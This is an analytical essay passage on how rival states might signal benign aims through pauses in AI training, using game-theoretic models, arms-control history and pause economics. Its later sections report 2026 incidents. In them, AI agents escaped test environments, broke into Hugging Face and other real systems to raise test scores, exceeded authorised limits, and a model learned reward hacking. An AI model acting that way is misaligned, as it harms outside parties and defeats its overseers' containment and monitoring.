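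Yoder illustrates the last point with China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with American-led institutions, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have done so, because cooperation protected its rapid economic rise. China therefore found it very hard to reassure the United States, whatever its aims were. A state that paused its AI development while its rivals were still strong enough to punish it for racing ahead would face the same doubt.

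### A government that changes its mind

A rival also has to consider who will govern the other state when it gains the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Standard models leave out Jervis's point that a state's aims can change, and approaching dominance might itself make a government more aggressive.

Let *p* be the probability that a benign government turns greedy before it obtains the advantage. If the rival does not attack, it expects to lose *pV_B*. If it attacks, it loses *c* for certain. It will therefore refrain only if

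*p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*.

If the rival would lose 1 from war and 10 from being exploited, it will tolerate at most a 10% chance that the government turns greedy. A risk of 2% a year would add up to 9.6% over five years and 11.4% over six, so the reassurance would last five years but not six. A rival that thought its survival was at stake might put the loss from exploitation at 100, and would then tolerate only a 1% chance.

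The condition is too generous if the rival isn't certain that the government is benign today. If the rival's trust were only 95%, and a greedy government would exploit the advantage, the tolerable chance of a change would fall from 10% to about 5%. The condition also assumes that a government that turned greedy would exploit the advantage, which makes it too strict if a penalty would deter that government. A penalty of at least *V_D* would give the new government the same reason to refrain as any other greedy government. The danger is greatest if the penalty is too small, perhaps because nobody foresaw how much a later government would want the prize.

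Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help because repeated contact, unlike a single impressive gesture, gives a rival fresh evidence about whether a government's aims have changed.

### Why Kydd reaches a different answer

Kydd's model always contains a first step that a greedy state would refuse to take and other states would accept, but most of Patell and Guest's models contain no such step. The difference comes from what a greedy state gives up by taking the step and what it can win afterwards.

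In Kydd's game, a greedy state loses more than a benign one from a larger first round, and with Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, both types gain equally from a rival's trust. In the game with a decisive strategic advantage, sunk costs are the same for both types, but a greedy state gains far more from its rival's trust. In the numerical example, the signal is worth 11 to a greedy state and 1 to a benign one.

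Patell and Guest's payoffs can be used to calculate how much extra a greedy state would have to lose today. Suppose a benign state loses *s* by taking a step and a greedy state loses *s* + *g*. The benign state will take the step only if *s* is no larger than *c*, its loss from the war it avoids. The greedy state will refuse only if *s* + *g* is at least *V_D* + *c*. Both conditions can hold only if *g*, the greedy state's extra loss, is at least as large as *V_D*, the prize. A few weeks of delay would hardly cause a loss that large if the greedy state expected to dominate its rivals for decades afterwards.

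This negative result assumes that the state is certain to obtain the advantage and can exploit it without risk. It also assumes that a benign state gains nothing from trust beyond avoiding a war, which is why it will sacrifice so little. People who disagree about AI may well disagree about these assumptions. If a benign state valued a lasting settlement more than a greedy state valued dominance, it would be willing to sacrifice more than the greedy state, and even a sunk cost could distinguish the two.

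The rival's response to a missing signal matters just as much. In the game, the rival attacks, so a greedy state that doesn't signal loses the prize. But a rival might instead just speed up its own AI development. Suppose a greedy state would then have a 60% chance of gaining the advantage if it refused to pause, and a 40% chance if it paused and its rival relaxed. With a prize worth 10, pausing would reduce its expected gain from 6 to 4, so it might well refuse. A pause is therefore more informative if the rival would respond to a refusal by racing than if it would respond by attacking.

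The signals in these models also don't reduce the state's future power, but a long pause might. Suppose a pause cut the state's chance of gaining the advantage from certainty to 10%. A greedy state threatened with attack would still agree to the pause, since it would expect to gain 1 instead of losing 1 in a war. The rival could also accept the pause, because a 10% chance of losing 10 is no worse for it than a war. The pause would make the rival safer without revealing anything about the state's aims.

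### What an uncertain rival needs

Patell and Guest do not regard their hardest case as the most realistic. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries' sovereignty. A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. In any of these cases, a modest increase in the rival's confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

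With the same numbers, if the rival is certain that the advantage is coming and no penalty is in place, it will refrain from attacking only if its trust is at least 90%. If it instead sees a 50% chance that the advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that this state will get it first, the overall chance is 25%, and trust of 60% is enough. If the two probabilities were 10% and 50%, the overall chance would be 5%, and the rival would not think a preventive war worthwhile even against a state it knew to be greedy.

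These thresholds rise with the loss the rival expects from being exploited. If it put that loss at 100 instead of 10, it would need 96% trust in the case where 60% had been enough. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war over AI is.

A rival that decides against war may still continue to race, so preventing an attack is easier than getting the rival to pause too. Kydd's game is closer to the problem of getting a rival to pause, while Patell and Guest's game is closer to the problem of a leader whose rivals are frightened enough to strike.

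### Why honest states pay as well

Even an honest state usually gives something up when it reassures a rival, although in theory it loses nothing by tying its hands. Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince an opponent that it will fight for something. A state that means to fight can stake its reputation on a threat without losing anything, because it does not intend to back down. If it buys weapons to make the threat believable, it also becomes stronger. But steps that signal good intentions by making a state less able to exploit its rival usually make it less able to defend itself too.

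Yoder shows how this affects the main military steps in the literature. A state that cuts its forces or passes up an easy chance to expand gives up power that could protect it from its rival or from third parties. An arms control agreement is convincing only if its terms favour the rival, since a greedy state would willingly sign one that favoured itself. A state can show good faith by buying only defensive weapons, but this makes it less secure if offensive weapons are more efficient. If defensive weapons are more efficient, a benign state loses nothing by buying them, but many greedy states will buy them too.

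Kydd suggests that leaders could tie their hands by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, so that voters would object to aggression. Yoder replies that such voters might also stop a benign government from dealing firmly with other enemies. A pause in AI development creates a similar problem if a third country keeps training its own models. The pausing state may not want to exploit the rival it is trying to reassure, but it may still have good reasons to fear falling behind the third country.

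These costs help greedy states, which can copy, with little sacrifice, the small steps that cautious benign states are willing to take. Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance, citing formal models in which some signals remain partly credible while power is shifting. In one proposed remedy, the rival opposes a rising state to a limited extent whatever that state does. A greedy state then gains less from pretending to be benign, because good behaviour no longer lets it rise unopposed. However, a benign state faces the same opposition undeservedly.

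## Why cautious plans start with reversible steps, and whether such steps add up

Cautious plans for restraint usually begin with a small, reversible concession. A government that is unsure of its rival's aims may know more about them next year, but it can act on that knowledge only if it has not given up something it cannot get back. This reason for starting with reversible steps has little to do with signalling.

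### The value of being able to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out this reasoning for decisions about nature, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated it in its simplest form. A government decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. It can develop preserved land later, but it can never restore developed land. It learns how much each use will be worth in the second period only when that period begins, so preserving the land now lets it make the later choice with better information. Option value is the amount by which this information raises the expected result. Even a government that is indifferent to risk gains from it.

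The same arithmetic applies to a state considering whether to dismantle some of its data centres permanently as part of an understanding with a rival. Suppose it would gain 10 from lasting mutual restraint if the rival is benign, and lose 20 if the rival is greedy. With trust at 80%, dismantling is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. But the state could instead switch the data centres off for a year, lose 1 by doing so, and see what the rival does. If the year reveals the rival's type, the state will dismantle only when the rival is benign, and the plan is worth 8 − 1 = 7 on average. At 60% trust, dismantling at once would lose 2 on average, while starting with a year's suspension would still be worth 5, so the state would make a concession only if it could suspend first.

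Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If the state learned nothing during the year, it would lose 1 to the delay and then face the same gamble as before. At 80% trust, waiting and then taking the gamble would be worth 3, which is less than dismantling at once. With these numbers, suspension is the better first step only if a greedy rival has more than a one-in-four chance of revealing itself during the year. A greedy rival that knows it is on trial has good reason to behave, so the trial needs to tempt it to misbehave.

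Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, discusses the argument that governments should put off controls on global warming until the science improves. Delay avoids committing money to measures that may prove unnecessary, but it lets the planet keep warming, and some of the damage may be irreversible. AI restraint has the same difficulty, because a state that pauses may lose a lead it can't regain, while one that carries on may help create systems that nobody can recall. Option value is a reason to keep choices open, but people who disagree about these two dangers will disagree about which policy does that.

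### Small concessions with the guard kept up

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, which he described as an arms race in reverse. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then makes a small concession without waiting for a treaty. It varies the kinds of concession it makes and takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. It keeps its ability to retaliate throughout.

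Bidgood, an arms control specialist, notes that Osgood's 1980 version of the strategy had ten criteria and emphasized protecting the initiator much more if the other side defected. She argues that Presidents Kennedy and George H. W. Bush both used the approach. In September 1991, for instance, Bush announced deep unilateral cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later.

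Svenn Lindskold, another psychologist, reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and judged it broadly favourable to Osgood's method. His later experiment, reported in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), set 96 people against a simulated player who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and all the time in the last block of rounds. In between, the simulated player either continued as before or announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation. This design can test whether conciliation draws cooperation from the other side, but not whether people can tell a sincere conciliator from a false one, because the simulated player had no aims to hide.

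Bidgood reports an objection by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which reciprocates small gestures will prove trustworthy when the stakes are higher and the temptation to cheat is greater. The initiator's retaliatory forces limit the damage a greedy rival can do, but they don't reveal whether a rival is greedy. They also limit how much the initiator's gestures can reassure the rival, since it can see that the initiator has kept its weapons.

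### Reversible slowdowns in AI

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar thinking to AI companies. Each company would delay its next frontier release by two weeks, then lengthen the minimum gap between releases by two weeks each time, up to a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. A frontier release means the first public deployment of a model above an agreed threshold of capability or computation. The companies would use the extra time for safety tests, and could shorten the gaps again if anyone defected. A company that now releases a model every six weeks would wait 8, 10 and then 12 weeks. It would reach the 12-week ceiling after 30 weeks, having made three releases instead of five.

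The post argues that leading Chinese companies might join because they are already some months behind, so they would lose little from a few weeks' delay. That makes it easier for them to agree, but it also makes their agreement a weaker signal. A company could also keep training its best models and using them privately while it delayed their release. A greedy government whose companies joined would then lose some sales and publicity but perhaps no capability. The post is about companies easing commercial pressure on one another, and for that purpose the small loss is an advantage.

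Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for what he calls "building the brakes". He wants companies and governments to gain the ability to restrain AI development, so that they can use it if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. This ability would give a state the option of restraint while committing it to very little in advance. It would also give rivals little evidence of that state's aims, because even a government that hoped to dominate them would want to be able to stop a system it could not control.

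But Carlsmith also gives a reason why modest gestures might matter. He supposes that the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country rushes to build superintelligent AI, 60% if its competitor gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that believed such figures might well prefer mutual restraint even if it cared strongly about winning. The two countries could then be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. If both governments prefer mutual restraint but each doubts that the other will hold back, a small step could help by showing willingness. It would help much less if one of them seriously suspected the other of wanting to rush ahead while its rival held back.

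### Whether small signals add up

If each concession were independent evidence, a series of small ones would soon be persuasive. Suppose a benign state is twice as likely as a greedy one to take each step. Trust would then rise from 20% to 33% after one step, 50% after two and 67% after three. Ten steps would take it above 99%.

This calculation treats each decision as independent, but the same government makes all of them for much the same reasons. Suppose instead that half of greedy governments are impatient and refuse any restraint, while the other half will take any step that sacrifices little in order to be trusted later. Benign governments take every step. The first step raises trust from 20% to 33%, because the impatient governments refuse it. The remaining greedy governments are all patient and take every later step too, so trust is still 33% after ten steps.

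The truth probably lies between these extremes, since governments change their minds and lose patience. But trust could grow very slowly. If one in ten of the remaining greedy governments dropped out at each further step, it would take seven more steps to raise trust from 33% to 50%. Yoder and Haynes gave their subjects only one trial round, so their experiment does not show how people would interpret a longer series.

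Osgood's advice to vary the concessions is useful because steps that get in the way of different ambitions provide more independent evidence than the same step repeated. A government that wants to dominate at sea might readily limit its missiles but refuse to limit its navy. In AI, a government might not mind delaying releases but object strongly to foreign inspectors in its data centres. However, a greedy government that values its rival's trust highly enough would still take all of these steps.

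Splitting a concession into smaller steps protects a cautious benign state, but it also protects a greedy state that imitates one. With the payoffs used earlier and trust at 20%, a greedy state refuses a single trial round worth 40% of the main decision, but four rounds worth 10% each deter it less. If the rival expects only benign states to cooperate in the first small round, a greedy state can cooperate once, see whether the rival has done the same, and stop if it hasn't. It makes the other three sacrifices only in the one case in five where the rival has turned out to be benign and is worth deceiving. Its expected sacrifice is 60% smaller than with the single larger round, so it now gains by imitating a benign state.

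### Raising the stakes

One remedy, from economists who study partnerships, is to start with small stakes and then raise them. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who are unsure of each other. They set the stakes together, and then each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson (2002), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds in a similar model that the best arrangements generally start small and grow, and that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the outset. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, shows that small initial gestures can also build trust in a group of any size, which matters if more than two countries are developing advanced AI.

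Small stakes limit what a good partner loses to an early betrayal. Whether a bad partner betrays early depends on what it could gain by waiting. Suppose a greedy state could gain 1 by cheating today, ignoring anything it earns from cooperation in the meantime. If it could gain 10 by cheating at the next stage, it will wait as long as it sees more than a 10% chance of getting there. If it could gain only 1.5, it needs to see more than a 67% chance. So when stakes jump from trivial to enormous, its rival learns almost nothing from its good behavior before the dangerous stage.

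Experimental work also supports this. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Starting Small*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with different amounts at stake each time. The researchers assumed that some people will cooperate if their opponent is likely enough to do so too. Such people can sustain more cooperation if the stakes are larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger".

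Partners who fix the schedule of stakes in advance may also learn about each other faster than partners who keep revising it. In Watson's 2002 model, partners quickly reveal which type they are. He contrasts this with his earlier model, in which an arrangement must survive the partners' chances to renegotiate it. Two governments that have just completed a successful first exchange might want to skip to something more ambitious. A greedy government that foresees this has more reason to cooperate in the first exchange.

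The phased slowdown's best feature as a signal is that its stakes rise over time, and its delay grows in regular two-week increments, without sudden jumps. However, governments can only partly choose their stakes, unlike the partners in Watson's models. If AI systems improve quickly, cheating next year may be worth many times what it is worth today, so the temptation to cheat could rise steeply even though the delays grow gradually.

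### How irreversibility slows cooperation

If reversible steps reveal so little, governments might do better to take steps they can't reverse. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two players who choose a level of cooperation in every round and can later raise it but never lower it. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each player benefits from the other's cooperation but would rather not cooperate itself. Lockwood and Thomas suggest disarmament as one application, because complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild.

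Irreversible concessions help cooperation because neither player can take them back, but this also means that neither can punish cheating by withdrawing its own. The only punishment is to withhold further concessions, so each player must always have something more to offer. Two states in this position cannot go straight to full cooperation, because neither would then have anything left to withhold.

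In one of the examples, a player's payoff in each round is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and a payoff in the next round is worth 80% of the same payoff today. The players would be best off if both cooperated at level 1. The best path they can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.5 and then 0.56. It reaches only about 0.69 by the tenth round and never passes 0.8. Close to full cooperation, one more step adds almost nothing to their joint payoff, but each player is still tempted to hold back.

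If the same players could return to zero whenever they liked, they could cooperate fully from the first round. A player who cheated would gain 1 in that round and nothing afterwards, while steady cooperation would bring 0.5 in every round, worth 2.5 today. The eventual loss from irreversibility is small, because each player gets 0.48 a round at level 0.8, compared with 0.50 at level 1. The loss from the slow start is larger, since each gets only 0.32 in the first round. With other payoffs, where the joint gains rise in a straight line up to a ceiling, players who are patient enough gradually approach the ceiling, but less patient ones never begin to cooperate and lose all the gains.

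In an earlier version of the paper, Lockwood and Thomas allowed each player to take back a small share of its cooperation. This makes cheating more profitable but punishment harsher, and they found that the second effect is larger, so the players can sustain more cooperation. The result is a good argument for keeping some ability to reverse, but it does not show that reversible steps build trust, because the players know each other's preferences from the start. The model explains how two states that would both like to cheat can keep a bargain, and does not address how a state could reveal benign aims.

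Chisik (1998) finds that irreversibility can be more helpful in trade. As two countries lower their tariffs, their firms specialise and build capacity to suit the partner's market. They cannot recover that investment if the agreement collapses, so cheating becomes more expensive every year, and an agreement that began with small tariff cuts can progress to larger ones. Scrapping chips or missiles is also irreversible, but it gives their former owner no such reason to keep cooperating.

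### A test moratorium and a missile treaty

The Cold War moratorium on nuclear testing was a reversible step. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from testing from November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. This required little sacrifice at first, because all three had just completed long series of tests and had results to study, so even a government with greedy aims could easily have joined. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice.

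The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, a day or so after announcing that it would, and carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States returned to underground testing within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. Both sides could easily leave the moratorium, but it still left the United States exposed because the United States was far less prepared to resume testing and so had a longer breakout time.

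The resumption did not prove that Soviet leaders had been insincere in 1958. They pointed to French nuclear tests, which had begun in 1960, and to growing tension over Berlin. But a rival has to judge a reversal without knowing the motive, and greedy states are more likely to reverse. Suppose a pause has raised trust from 33% to 50%, and that a benign state would later resume 20% of the time and a greedy one 60%. If the state does resume, trust falls to 25%, lower than before the pause. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. A plan could reduce this loss of trust by allowing reversal only after a breach by the rival, provided that both sides could agree on what had happened.

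Restraint that is easy to reverse may also make both sides nervous while it lasts. If each thinks the other could resume at any moment and gain from going first, each has a reason to prepare in secret. Signs of that preparation look much the same whether a side is afraid or seeking an advantage.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, with each side's inspectors observing the other's work. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The Soviet Union had given up far more missiles than the United States and could not have replaced them quickly, so the treaty was better evidence of its aims than the moratorium had been. The two sides destroyed the missiles in stages over three years, so each could have stopped if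 the other had.

The INF Treaty was hard to reverse, but it exposed neither side to much danger, because both kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. An AI developer that gave up its most capable systems might have no comparable protection. The treaty's effect was also not permanent. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, withdrew in August 2019, and sixteen days later tested a ground-launched missile of a range the treaty had banned. Both countries had destroyed the old missiles but kept the knowledge and industry needed to make new ones.

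## Pausing a training run

A developer that stops a training run keeps everything it needs to start again, whereas the INF Treaty's two signatories had to destroy their missiles. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, because large clusters of chips often break down. In a cost model by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, a cluster has between 149 and 249 interruptions a month and is down 13% to 28% of the time, or 37 to 48 minutes per interruption. Engineers who restart runs five to eight times a day could easily restart one after a deliberate pause.

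Developers can also go back to an older checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without completing its tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began.

Reversing a pause therefore takes almost no technical effort. If a pause reveals anything about a state's aims, it does so through what the state loses while the run is stopped.

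### What the developer loses

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Leaving that many GPUs idle for two weeks would waste about 34 million GPU-hours, worth roughly $100 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

A well-organised developer would lose much less, because it would use the chips for other projects. It would lose only the difference in value between the stopped run and whatever replaced it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) relays advice that developers should plan in advance which projects would use the freed chips, and should avoid promising release dates.

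Delayed revenue may be a larger cost than idle chips. Existing products keep selling during a pause, so the developer loses only the extra income the delayed model would have earned. If a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a week until a better one replaced it, a two-week delay would cost $400 million, four times as much as the idle chips. The pause might cost no revenue if safety checks would have held up the release anyway.

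A pause could help a lab keep its staff or cause some to leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI, and quotes Andrew Freedman, the head of an AI safety nonprofit, who argued that even more researchers would leave without a pause. A long halt might instead drive away researchers who joined to build the most capable models. Repairs also take staff time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

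OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they paused, so each had a reason to worry about releasing a model later than the other. Investors might dislike a delay, but they might also welcome the caution. A government that halted every developer in its territory would affect far more people. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

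A greedy government would bear all of these costs about as easily as a benign one. It would be less willing to lose its lead, because it wants to exploit that lead. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 acknowledging that no company could slow down alone, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI. How much a pause reveals about a government's intentions therefore depends mostly on how much of a lead it gives up, which may be much less than the length of the pause suggests.

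### What carries on during a pause

A developer that stops its largest run can still do research on algorithms, collect data, train smaller models and order chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A pause that stopped only final runs would have left about 90% of that spending unaffected.

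The estimate doesn't show that 90% of progress would continue during a pause. Epoch AI stresses that it covers one company in one year. Researchers also use large runs to learn which ideas from small experiments still work at scale, so a pause may soon leave them short of useful things to test.

Construction continues during a pause. OpenAI used the same newsletter to explain its August 2026 pause and to announce that it was joining an AI infrastructure project of about 8 gigawatts in southern Ohio. The project's chips, when they arrive, will help the company recover any time it lost.

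A developer can also use a pause to improve its later training. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks its models practise on) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated those only after fixing them. A company that cared only about winning might well have done the same, since faulty tasks produce worse models.

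### How long it takes to catch up

The time lost can be estimated from the length of the pause, *P*, and the share of normal progress that continues during it, *s*. When the pause ends, the developer is (1 − *s*)*P* behind where it would otherwise have been. If it then works *r* times as fast as before, with *r* above 1, it catches up after

(1 − *s*)*P* / (*r* − 1).

Suppose half of normal progress continues during a two-week pause. The developer finishes the pause one week behind and, if it then works 20% faster than normal, needs five weeks to catch up. After a twelve-week pause, it would be six weeks behind and need thirty weeks. Breakout time can therefore be months even if the run restarts within an hour.

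New safeguards may prevent the developer from working faster after a pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring OpenAI added uses extra computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference (computation used to run a model) that it covers. If that overhead applied to all of a developer's computation, the same chips would do about 17% less useful work, equivalent to losing nearly nine weeks a year. The true loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of the work, but over a year it could still exceed the loss from a two-week pause.

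A long pause also creates problems that a breakdown does not. The engineers take on other projects, and training methods improve until the saved model is no longer worth finishing. The developer would then probably start a new run, which could take months. A state that expected to need its lead back quickly should count that time as part of the risk of pausing.

### How long a persuasive pause would have to be

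Suppose two rival states are considering a one-year halt to large training runs and want to test each other first with a shorter pause. Assume one of them is four months ahead. Real estimates of such a lead usually compare the dates on which each country's best released models reached the same scores on public tests, so they miss unreleased models and differences in how many chips each side could use next.

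A two-week pause would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead if the rival carried on and the paused state made no progress. If the stakes grow in proportion to time, a two-week pause has 2/52 of the stakes of the later decision, so the first-round stakes, α, are about 0.04. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, α must be between 0.20 and 0.25 when trust is 10%, which means a pause of 2.4 to 3 months. When trust is 20%, the pause must last nearly five to eight months.

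Two weeks would be the right length for a pause only if trust were just under 2%, where the workable range is even narrower. At any higher level of trust, a greedy government would willingly pause for two weeks to gain its rival's confidence.

At 10% trust, a persuasive pause would last 2.4 to 3 months and would use up 60% to 75% of the leading state's lead if the rival secretly carried on. A state that expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage might think this reckless, particularly if it were unsure that its lead was really four months. A two-week pause would be safe, because it would leave the state three and a half months ahead, but it would not persuade the rival.

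The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that stakes grow in proportion to time. The table compares this assumption with two alternatives. In one, losses grow steadily until the four-month lead is gone and then stop, because only the lead mattered. In the other, losses grow with the square of time, because a rival gains little in a fortnight but in a year could turn a four-month deficit into an eight-month lead.

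| How losses grow | α for a two-week pause | Pause needed at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time, over the whole year | 0.04 | 2.4 to 3 months |
| In proportion to time, until the lead has gone | 0.11 | 3.5 to 4.3 weeks |
| With the square of time | 0.0015 | 5.4 to 6 months |

The required pause varies from under a month to half a year, and the three ranges do not overlap. Two governments could agree on how much they trust each other and still fail because they disagree about how the value of time changes.

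The required length of the trial pause can also depend on how much each step stops. If the trial let half of normal progress continue while the year-long halt also stopped research and smaller runs, a week of the trial would delay progress only as much as half a week of the halt. With proportional stakes, the trial would have to last 4.8 to 6 months.

Treating a pause as a smaller halt has another weakness. Kydd's model reduces all the payoffs by the same proportion, including the benefit of mutual restraint. But two weeks of joint restraint might bring no safety benefit if researchers need months to solve the problem they are working on. A benign state would then have less reason to take the risk than the model assumes, and the longest pause it would accept would be shorter.

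### Earlier plans and promises to pause

The companies' own plans for pausing had a different aim, to stop a dangerous model from getting ahead of the precautions against it. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find security flaws or help design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Everyone then investigates the danger and adds precautions. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

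Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, developers would stop the training run, hold back similar models, restrict access to those already on sale and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure that developers should stop the research itself, so a company could still improve its methods during the pause.

The scheme has four proposed versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or the law. Competition law is a serious obstacle to the voluntary versions, because rivals who agree to hold back products may break it. An independent auditor who notifies the other developers might reduce the problem.

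A coordinated pause appeals to a company worried about its competitors because they stop too. Joining one is weaker evidence of a country's aims, since a greedy government would also want dangerous models stopped. A government would reveal more by accepting an outside auditor, if the auditor could see enough to expose a secret run.

Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, but it removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

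A company that fears exploitation can reasonably restrain itself only while it has a clear lead. But a promise that lapses when the race is close gives a rival little assurance, since that is when the rival most needs it. The change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a pledge when it writes the policy itself. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, which would leave each participant less exposed than pausing alone.

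### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nine days later Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Both companies stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards.

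OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, and it wanted stronger evidence that its models would behave as intended before starting its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the work resumed. Anthropic used its pause to build software that detects attempts to escape a training environment.

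OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then attacked the company's defences and found flaws for it to repair. Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed news that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, likewise says that OpenAI held the model back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

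| What stopped | Length | What happened next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, from an undisclosed date | The run restarted, but some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold | OpenAI |
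| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | "Several weeks" | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August | Anthropic |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October | The Tribune |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From its planned October date | OpenAI still cited it as a model it was holding back on 18 November | OpenAI |

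Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presented these decisions as a message to a foreign government. Anthropic described its own measures as pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed. It distinguished this from pacing across the field, which it said needs verifiable coordination between government and industry. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay Astra, which suggests that the company made the decision itself.

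A greedy government would have had little reason to object to any of these pauses. It would also want its companies to stop their agents from breaking into other people's computers, and to repair a training system that leaked. If companies would pause after such incidents 90% of the time in a benign state and 85% of the time in a greedy one, seeing a pause would raise a rival's trust from 20% to only 21%.

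The United States also lost little of its lead because of the pauses. Each company stopped only part of its work, and other American developers could carry on. OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its pause. Companies can keep releasing models during a training pause because they finish training each one well before its release, so any loss would appear in later models.

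OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its systems. It did not publish a figure, and the phrase covers engineering work as well as stopped runs. The expense and delay may have been large for the company but made almost no difference to the competition between countries.

The September pause gives some idea of breakout time in practice. OpenAI restarted eleven days after it stopped, although restoring a checkpoint would have taken perhaps an hour. It spent the time looking for and fixing weaknesses. A company that wanted to abandon its restraint could have skipped the repairs and restarted much sooner, at the risk of another escape. Eleven days is therefore closer to an upper limit on restart time than to a typical figure.

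Outsiders had trouble establishing even the pause's dates. Shepparton News reported in August that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week pause had begun. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival relying on OpenAI's announcements could have thought for those three weeks that the pause was continuing.

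Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the first of the pauses a positive sign. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay. Freedman also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but warned that market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment from inside the company would influence how long such efforts lasted.

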